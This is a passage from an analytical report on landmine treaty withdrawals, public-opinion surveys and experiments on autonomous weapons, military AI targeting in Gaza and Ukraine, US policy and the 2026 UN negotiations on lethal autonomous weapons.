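The 3% figure does not represent either group, since almost all of one group left and none of the other did. Ukraine is in the last row only because it could not lawfully leave.

A forecaster in 2021 would have started from an even lower figure. If the treaty had 140 members on average over the 26 years from 1999 to 2024, that makes 3,640 country-years without an exit. By the approximation used above for nuclear crises, the highest yearly risk compatible with that record is 3 divided by 3,640, or about 0.08% per country. With 165 members, that is about one exit every seven years. If countries decided independently at that rate, the chance of five or more giving notice in a single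 year would be less than one in a million, yet five gave notice within eight weeks. The record came from years in which hardly any member needed mines, so it gave no information about what members would do when they needed them.

The 83% is also uncertain because it comes from only six cases. The true rate for such countries could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%. Four of the six acted together, so there were perhaps only three separate decisions, two of them to leave. It is also easy to choose the right comparison group once the outcome is known.

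Norway is the most instructive of the six. It belongs to the same alliance and has the same neighbour, but its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is 1,340 kilometres. It also hosted the 1997 Oslo conference where negotiators agreed the treaty's text. Norway may have needed mines less or cared more about the ban, and one case isn't enough to tell which. Lebanon joined the treaty although Israel and Hezbollah had fought a war on its territory in 2024, which suggests that danger alone doesn't determine whether a state accepts the ban.

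Before 2022, the usual peacetime indicators would have been about the same for all six countries. Each had accepted every obligation in the treaty, and a poll would probably have found large majorities in every country agreeing that mines are wrong. The countries differed in how much they stood to gain from mines if Russia attacked, which neither treaty membership nor a general poll measures. Schwartz's objection to easy tests of the nuclear norm applies here too.

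Survey experiments are useful here because they are one of the few peacetime methods that can vary the threat. In 2021, researchers could have asked Finns and Norwegians to imagine Russian troops massing at the border, told half of them that mines would slow an invasion by a week, and compared the two groups' answers. People might have misjudged how they would respond to a real invasion. But a large gap between the groups would have been a sign that support for the ban was conditional, at a time when every official indicator showed complete acceptance.

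### How the record fits the four tests

No one can check whether the governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty were the ones whose publics objected least to landmines, because there are no comparable polls from several countries.

The ranking test is nearly as uninformative, because the munitions-factory experiment left mines out. Armies have used mines in a larger number of recent wars than chemical weapons, which would fit a ranking that put mines next to cluster munitions, which Americans disliked only mildly. But that placement is a guess, and mines are so cheap and easy to make that armies might use them often whatever people thought of them.

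Measures of how support changes with circumstances fit the landmine record better. In the nuclear experiments, support for a forbidden weapon rises when it works better than the alternative and when more of the respondents' own soldiers are in danger. The five governments decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty as mines proved effective and an attack seemed more likely. The invasion alone was not enough, as the Finnish military's confidence in June 2022 shows. By 2025 Russian minefields had also held up the Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the United States had suggested it might attach conditions to defending its allies. Either could have been decisive, so an experiment that varied only the threat of invasion might have predicted an exit three years too early.

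Peacetime measures did worst at predicting durability. No country left the treaty in its first 26 years, and then five did within two months. Those five governments have given up their promise not to use mines, but it is still uncertain whether they would use them, because the war that would test this has not happened. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, and the Finnish Foreign Ministry says in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that the withdrawal allows planning for their return to begin. The Baltic states' defence plans include anti-personnel mines but would lay them only once fighting had started.

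## Surveys and experiments on autonomous weapons

Researchers began polling the public about autonomous weapons in 2013, when campaigners were trying to stop a technology they saw coming. This norm therefore has an early baseline, whereas hardly anyone polled the public about landmines before governments decided whether to keep them. Scholars have disagreed from the start about how to interpret those early polls.

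### The argument over the public conscience

Under the Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, people in situations that no treaty covers are still protected by the laws of humanity and "the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch invoked the clause against autonomous weapons in 2012, arguing that many people find the idea of machines killing without supervision shocking, as Charli Carpenter explained on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter, who later co-wrote the replication of the Iran survey, decided to find out how many people felt this way. In Good Authority, she describes telling a conference of experts that anyone who thinks the public conscience matters should be willing to measure it.

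In May 2013 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 39% strongly opposed it, 16% somewhat opposed it, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. A majority (53%) supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill. Some respondents read "killer robots" and others a more neutral phrase, but the wording had no significant effect.

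Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. According to Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), many unsure respondents leaned towards caution, and supporters' most common reason was protecting American troops. Opposition was higher among people with military connections, and highest among active-duty troops. The finding about active-duty troops is very weak, since a representative sample of 1,000 American adults would contain only about five of them.

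Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm this opposition was in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). With no added context, 48% of his respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Others read descriptions that varied in whether the weapons would protect American troops and whether they worked better than the alternatives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, gives two of the results. Support was 61% when the weapons protected troops and were more effective, and 41% when they were offensive and no more effective. The second figure is close to the 38% support with no description, so most of the rise to 61% came from the favourable information.

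Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any answer, and that Horowitz had presented the weapons' possible advantages as facts while leaving out malfunctions and dead civilians. Her deeper objection was that conscience differs from opinion. A person can think something wrong and still accept it when a survey stipulates that it is necessary and effective, as some people do with torture in a ticking-bomb scenario. She added that 50% of respondents stayed strongly opposed even after reading the favourable information. That can't be true of the most favourable version, in which 61% were supporters.

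Horowitz replied that he had claimed only to show that opinion was still too malleable for anyone to declare that the weapons violated the public conscience, not to measure that conscience. He had left out unfavourable descriptions because Carpenter had already found opposition without them, and the harder test was whether favourable ones would shift it. He also doubted that unprompted questions measure opinion on autonomous weapons as cleanly as they seem to, because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and many people have no real opinion until politicians or campaigners give them one.

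Carpenter has the stronger legal argument, but Horowitz asked the more useful question for forecasting restraint, because a government that wants autonomous weapons will tell voters that they save soldiers' lives. Its opponents will talk about civilians, but nobody in his experiment heard that argument, so the 61% comes from people who heard only one side.

The campaign against autonomous weapons commissioned its own polls from Ipsos. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports 56% opposition in January 2017 and 61% in a later poll of 26 countries. Support was highest in India (50%) and Israel (41%). Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) puts opposition at 62% in December 2020, among nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries. The rise may not be real, because the set of countries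 changed and the samples were representative of the general population in only 18 of the 28. The last two figures are close, but this is weak evidence that opposition will last, because the landmine ban also looked steady while nobody had a pressing reason to leave it.

### Errors, blame and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three of the campaigners' main arguments: that autonomous weapons will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander has found a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between two drones. A pilot picks one drone's target by remote control, and a computer program picks the other's. Respondents said which drone the commander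 should use.

When the story gave no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups read figures from previous operations on how often each type mistook civilians for insurgents. The researchers report the effect as odds ratios, which can be applied to the 7% to give approximate percentages:

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Prefer the autonomous drone |
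|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | About 60% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 65% |

The large jump between the second and third rows shows that much of the opposition rests on a belief about accuracy. In a separate survey, 300 people who were given no figures estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

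The last step, from 60% to 65%, was not statistically significant. Respondents seem to have cared which drone was safer, but not much about the margin. Between 35% and 40% stuck with the human pilot after reading that this put civilians in more danger. They are the study's best evidence for a norm in the demanding sense, one that people follow even when doing so has a downside, though some of them may not have believed the figures.

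Respondents had to pick one of the two drones, as in the forced-choice nuclear experiments, so the 60% doesn't measure approval of a strike.

Adding officers who would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, though campaigners might expect it to. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

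The evidence on dignity is ambiguous. A month after the main experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the same people again. Those who scored higher on concern for human dignity were less likely to prefer the autonomous drone. But one of the three items in the score was agreement that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is nearly the same attitude the score was meant to explain. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human and by a computer program, though 41% thought death by computer program was less ethical. Ordinary people seem to have a moral objection, but it may not be about dignity as philosophers suggest.

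The researchers conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better at telling civilians from fighters, and that regulation may therefore be unsustainable in the long run. A choice between two drones doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Respondents were given an undisputed error rate, while in a war the figures would come from an army with an interest in them. The researchers themselves cite experiments in which people forgive mistakes by humans more readily than those by machines, so one notorious accident could turn the public against the weapons despite years of good statistics.

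Researchers in Japan gave 445 people a scenario in which sending soldiers into a city would kill ten of them, 100 enemy combatants and 100 civilians, while sending autonomous weapons would kill 100 people on the other side, with no soldiers lost. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, respondents leaned towards the autonomous weapons. They did not favour remote-controlled weapons any more than autonomous ones when those were the alternative to soldiers in the same scenario. This may differ from the American result because each Japanese respondent compared one kind of weapon with soldiers, while the Americans compared the two kinds of drone directly. The Swiss citizenship study also found that some preferences appear only when people compare the options side by side.

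In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which announced the results in February 2026, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was highest in China. The lack of a significant enemy effect weakens the suspicion that terrorist targets had inflated approval in earlier studies. The similar responses across countries suggest that sensitivity to error is probably not unique to Americans.

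### Six uses of military AI

Most of this research is about a weapon that picks its own victims, which is an extreme case of what armies do with AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about a wider range. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Each person rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 to 7:

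| | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Finds supply routes in satellite images | Identifies targets for future air strikes |
| AI works under human control | Recommends evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| AI acts alone | Controls drones that jam communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the others, and the bottom right-hand use lowest of all. Among the lethal uses, ratings fell as the machine's authority grew. Even so, the average for the least popular use was no lower than the middle of the scale in eight of the nine countries. The exception was the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

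This is far from the 62% opposition that the same polling company found in 2020. Five more years of news about drones may have softened people's views. The question was also worded much more mildly, describing an "AI-controlled defense system" on a battlefield with no civilians present. Jungherr and colleagues accept that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition. There is no way to tell how much of the difference is due to the wording rather than a change in views.

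Belief in AI's benefits to society was the study's strongest predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. Hawkishness was second, at 0.17. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had essentially no relationship with the overall score. In an unplanned analysis of only the fully autonomous lethal use, principled opposition was associated with lower support, but its standardised effect was about a quarter the size of that of belief in AI's benefits (0.17 against 0.74).

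People who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful, and so want their own army to have it. Another explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. This would also fit the finding that support rose with confidence in the international order, contrary to the researchers' prediction. If so, these people would have scored high on both principled opposition and support, making the effect of principled opposition look smaller than it is.

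Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were also more supportive, but by only about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have had much more reason to think about the subject.

Any norm this survey has found is narrow. It covers machines that kill without any human intervention, and people object much less to software that picks targets for someone else to approve. They presumably assume that the person approving the target exercises real judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on two ways in which that judgement can fail. Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer too readily, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it even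 when it is better. Respondents' approval of a "human in the loop" does not show whether they would approve of a human with automation bias.

### Which objections would last

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, offer a theory of which attitudes to new weapons will be stable. The article appeared in *Conflict Management and Peace Science* and sorts people in two ways. Some hold their view as a moral conviction, a matter of right and wrong, and others as a preference. Some are concerned with what the weapon inherently is, and others with its outcomes. Together these make four kinds of reasoning, which might sound like this in the mouths of opponents (the examples are invented):

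| | Concerned with what the weapon is | Concerned with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | "No machine should decide to kill a person." | "It's wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians." |
| No moral conviction | "I don't like the idea of robots in the army." | "It'll break down too often to be worth the money." |

Horowitz and Maxey used two surveys from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of Americans, to validate the framework. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents of autonomous weapons had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all whether the weapons protected civilians.

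The framework is useful because it separates four kinds of objection that a poll reporting 55% opposed combines. Better engineering could answer the objections in the right-hand column but not the one at the top left. Moral conviction alone does not guarantee stable opposition, however. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill more civilians than necessary would have a moral reason to favour autonomous weapons if the weapons killed fewer, and might hold that new view just as firmly.

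The framework does not yet show which attitudes will be stable. Sorting people by their reasons shows who has grounds to change their mind if the weapons improve. To learn who actually does, researchers would have to survey the same people again after something had tested their views, such as a war or a widely reported accident. People may also come up with a moral reason after they have taken a side, as Schwartz's respondents may have done when they called the nuclear strike ethical.

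The drone experiment comes closest to testing whether objections hold under pressure, and it is some evidence against the strongest version of the theory. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that people concerned about human dignity were often willing to set that concern aside when the autonomous drone was modestly safer, even though the concern should be an objection to the weapon itself. But their score did not separate convictions from preferences, so the people who set the concern aside may not have held what Horowitz and Maxey would call convictions.

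The poll and the drone experiment give roughly similar estimates of how many people might firmly oppose autonomous weapons. In the Ipsos poll that found 61% opposed, two-thirds of the opponents, or about 40% of all respondents, said that the weapons cross a moral line. In the drone experiment, 35% to 40% kept the human pilot even when this meant some additional harm to civilians. The samples come from different countries and the similarity could be a coincidence, but about a third seems a more sensible estimate of firm opposition than the poll's 61%.

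### When other countries have them

People's views also depend on what other countries are doing. In a 2018 poll of 2,000 American internet users, Brookings found that support for developing AI for warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) tested this in a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that either rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for the weapons.

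The study interprets its results as evidence that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon. That explanation fits adoption by rivals, but an ally's weapons pose little threat. People may also infer from an ally's decision that the weapon is acceptable, or that the debate about it is settled. Under either explanation, each country's adoption would make the next slightly easier, so a forecast of restraint that assumes opposition will stay at today's level as the weapons spread would be too optimistic.

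Competition from other countries had no effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want both the weapon and a treaty against it, much as Herzog found for nuclear deterrence and disarmament. Campaigners could fairly cite the support for a treaty and defence ministries the support for the weapon, though the same respondents might support both.

### Officers and officials

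There is little evidence from the people who would decide whether to use autonomous weapons, and most of it is about trust in the technology or reactions to threats. A conjoint experiment in October 2023 examined how much officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges trusted AI that advises on strategic decisions in a crisis. Their trust depended on a balance of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This attitude is more conditional than a taboo or enthusiasm, and it suggests that officers, like the public, would respond to evidence about how well a system works. The experiment doesn't show whether they would let an autonomous weapon fire.

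In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO to keep out. Some read a vague warning. Others read an explicit nuclear threat, and in one version of that threat, an automated system would launch the weapons if NATO crossed a line.

Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones and made people readier to give in. Automating the threat added to these effects in all three samples, though the researchers call the evidence somewhat inconsistent. The logic is that a computer would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal. The public thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, while the members of Parliament showed no significant difference. That could reflect a real gap between the groups or a lack of statistical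 power, since elite samples tend to be small.

The respondents were judging an enemy's system, so the experiment can't show whether British politicians would want one themselves. It does identify a temptation, because the system's advantage comes from removing the human, which a norm on human control would forbid. With most weapons, the advantage that tempts states to break a norm is a better chance of destroying the target. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union went most of the way toward removing the human with a system known as Dead Hand. It would detect a nuclear attack, check whether the leadership was still in contact, and if not pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who would make the final decision.

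No survey or experiment on autonomous weapons is as good as Logan's matched surveys on nuclear weapons, which found American officers and strategists more reluctant than the public to use them. The responses of the few military participants in Carpenter's research suggest the same pattern for autonomous weapons. But officers also have experience of losing drones when the enemy jams the link to the pilot, which could easily make them less reluctant than civilians to use autonomous weapons.

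### What respondents picture

Most people have never knowingly seen an autonomous weapon, whereas respondents in nuclear surveys have at least seen photographs of Hiroshima. One of Carpenter's undecided respondents pictured "the terminator in real life". Bareis and Bächle observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that even in expert debate it is often unclear which technologies the term refers to. The usual definition covers the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. A reader of Carpenter's blog post pointed out that no human chooses a landmine's victims either.

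Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States to see whether the same stories about intelligent machines resonate in each country. If the stories differ, people in different countries are picturing different things when they judge these weapons, and differences in national opposition rates may partly reflect the films they have seen.

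Even people who imagine a fairly ordinary drone seem to expect it to work badly. Respondents who were given no figures thought, on average, that an autonomous drone was more likely than not to misidentify its target. The researchers gave other groups much lower risks, partly because data on American drone strikes suggest that about one in eight of the people killed are civilians. Respondents without figures seem to be estimating from a general impression that machines go wrong.

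The scenarios describe the victims just as vaguely. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, cites two earlier studies in which American support for drone strikes was highest among people who learned nothing about the target's appearance, sex or location. His new experiment, on Americans and Israelis, varies whether an operator or a machine decides and whether words or pictures present the target as less than human. He expects pictures that reduce people to data to have the larger effect. The standard scenario, which refers only to unnamed "insurgents", may therefore get more approval than one that describes the victims as individuals.

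These impressions will change as people see more of the technology. *Adopting AI* (2023), which compares American attitudes toward autonomous cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defence in 2018 and 2020, argues that familiarity can lead to both trust and contempt. One theory of automation bias predicts that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts fall somewhere in between. If that theory is right, support for military AI could rise for some years just because the public learns a little about AI, even if nobody's moral beliefs change.

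### How the pattern compares with older weapons

As with nuclear weapons, simple polls find clear majorities against autonomous weapons, but opposition shrinks when the weapon works better or protects the respondent's own soldiers. Only a minority opposes them regardless of the advantage. Surveys have so far not found the steep drop in support seen for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons even when respondents are told the death toll is the same. However, nobody has measured autonomous weapons on the same scale, and they were not among the six weapons that Allison and colleagues ranked.

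The norms against nuclear and autonomous weapons differ most in how breaking them affects civilians. Using a nuclear weapon to save soldiers usually means killing far more civilians, so the rule against the weapon and the rule against killing civilians support each other. If autonomous weapons become more accurate than human pilots, the two rules will conflict, and when they did in the drone experiment, most people followed the rule about civilians. Goddard and Larkin worry that precise warheads will create the same conflict for the nuclear norm, but accuracy is a selling point of autonomous weapons from the beginning. Allison and colleagues also cite the argument that discriminating weapons such as autonomous systems may be easier to use because they allow "moral disengagement" from the killing.

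Other countries' behaviour also affects support for nuclear and autonomous weapons differently. Americans who oppose a nuclear strike often fear setting a precedent that others would follow, whereas news that other countries are developing autonomous weapons raises support for them. Concern about what others will do gives each government a reason not to be the first to break a rule, but it becomes a reason to join in once several countries have broken it.

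## How states have used and regulated autonomous targeting

Several armies already use software to find and choose targets. It is much harder to establish whether any army has let a weapon select and kill people without anyone approving the attack. Comparisons between military conduct and the surveys need to separate these two practices, because the public objects most to weapons that kill without human intervention. Campaigners and journalists often discuss them together.

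### Software that recommends targets

The most detailed evidence comes from Gaza. Israel's military has described a system called Habsora ("the Gospel"), which sifts intelligence and recommends targets, mostly buildings, to analysts. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a second system, Lavender, which scored people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people were listed by mistake if that rate held for the whole list.

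The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the software existed and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how meaningful those approvals were. Similar accounts from six insiders are good evidence that some approvals were perfunctory. They don't establish how common this was, and the military has not published records that would.

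In February 2024, an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the US military had used image-recognition software to help identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The software came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in pictures and video. The official said that people checked the software's suggestions.

### Weapons that attack without approval

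Jamming is the main reason for autonomy in Ukraine. A pilot steering a small drone often loses the radio link in the last few hundred metres, so both armies use drones whose software locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and completes the attack alone. This is well established, because manufacturers advertise the feature and soldiers describe using it.

The evidence is weaker for drones that search an area and choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian developer Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked this way on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Either claim could be true, but Saker had a product to sell and Ukraine had a reason to accuse Russia.

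ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have deployed drones able to strike independently in a few instances, but not widely. Activists would have an interest in describing the problem as larger, so this is probably a fair estimate. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) mentions growing alarm about such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but gives no details of particular attacks.

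The most famous reported case of autonomous targeting is doubtful. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya wrote that retreating fighters had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" the year before by drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. Many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had decided to kill. But the panel did not say which kind of weapon made the attacks, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

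Autonomous attacks on objects are much older and less controversial than autonomous attacks on people. Warships and air-defence batteries can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human operator may be too slow. Hardly anyone thinks this breaks a norm, so any norm that exists is probably about machines choosing to kill people.

### Why outsiders can't see most of it

Autonomous targeting leaves no physical trace comparable to a nuclear explosion, which is impossible to hide, or to the tear gas that inspectors found in samples from a Ukrainian trench. The Israeli-made Harop, which Azerbaijan used against Armenian forces in 2020, can attack under an operator's control or by itself, and its wreckage looks the same either way. The difference is in a setting and perhaps a log file, both of which belong to the army that fired the weapon.

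Recommendation systems are even harder to observe, because the relevant fact is what an officer considered in the seconds before approving a strike. The public knows about the 20 seconds only because officers talked to a journalist.

The people who know how autonomous a weapon is have reasons to mislead. Manufacturers gain from exaggerating its autonomy, while governments that have promised human control gain from understating it. A false accusation is also hard to disprove. A government accused of letting a drone choose its own targets could release the drone's log, but that would reveal how the weapon works, and critics could reasonably doubt that the log was genuine.

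Scholars judge a norm's strength partly by how others react to violations, but nobody can react to a violation they don't know about. A norm against autonomous killing could therefore appear strong for years while armies secretly broke it, then seem to collapse suddenly when one of them admitted doing so.

### American policy

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. Senior officials must review most new weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before they enter service. The exemptions include one for defending ships and bases against sudden attacks.

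The directive also requires training, testing, and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These measures would help reduce automation bias, but none of them requires a person to approve each strike.

President Trump wants looser rules. On 5 June 2026 he signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 directive and ordering it to review the text every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 requirements may already be out of date.

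A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect people if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He raised the risk to American troops first, then the risk to allies. In the survey experiments, the argument that autonomous weapons protect soldiers increases support for the weapons. Gallego used the same concern for soldiers to argue against them, reasoning that a badly tested weapon can endanger its own side.

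At the Pentagon, Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop robotic and autonomous capabilities across the armed services. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that it should begin work in late 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo, issued two months after Hegseth's proposal, that sets near-term deadlines for the preparations. If the command goes ahead, it will probably do more to entrench autonomous weapons than any change in the directive's wording, because it will have a budget, staff and officers whose careers depend on it.

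Specialists disagree about what the rules should cover. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. If the definition covers only the drone or missile, a system like Lavender counts as an intelligence tool, and the safeguards for autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

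### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, a group of government experts had instructions from 2023 to 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument".

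The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers, armies should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. Armies should also guard against automation bias, and responsibility for an attack can't pass to a machine.

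The elements apply to weapons that identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. This seems to rule out most of the well-documented cases, such as the Ukrainian pilot who chooses a vehicle before the software takes over and the officer who approves a name on a list. The elements most closely describe the practice for which there is the least evidence.

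Governments agreed only on general principles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the laws of war, wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. It complained that the experts had agreed to neither ban.

In November the members met in Geneva to decide what should follow. Their proposals differed on the legal force of the result and on how fast to work:

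| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol, binding on states that join it | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
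| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

Midway through the week of talks, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The final text doesn't reflect that majority. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. Two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

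*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, experts would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 the draft contained neither phrase, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty and relies partly on delegates' accounts, but news agencies also describe Russian objections as the main obstacle.

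The decision is a small step forward, since the experts must now write the instrument itself. Their report will recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol, but the report also requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can each still block a binding recommendation in 2028, as they could this year.

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution. On 29 October, 163 states in its disarmament committee, 92% of those that voted or abstained, supported a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. Five opposed it (the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China. But voting for a resolution doesn't commit a government to anything. In October, France and Germany joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing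 the Guardian. By the end of the November conference, France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" short of a binding protocol.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as states did for landmines. The main objection, which the Japanese government made in 2024, is that rules work only if the countries with the technology take part. A treaty without Russia, China and North Korea would restrict Japan but not these neighbours. However, the landmine ban influenced some countries that did not join, and the convention's own record is poor. Its members successfully banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them, but they have passed no new weapons law for about 30 years.

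The United States argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is enough and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. It accepts that people remain responsible for attacks but denies that anyone has shown a need to ban a particular kind of weapon, so it is challenging the proposed norm itself. The American argument is also close to the one that persuaded most respondents in the drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in which the autonomous drone was safer for civilians.

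### When suppliers and employees objected

Employees have constrained technology companies more visibly than voters have constrained governments. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, and by 2024 Maven was helping to choose targets in the Middle East. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

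In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, citing its rule against mass surveillance. The Guardian and its partners had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and intelligence sources said the recordings had helped in preparing air strikes. Microsoft employees had protested for months. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

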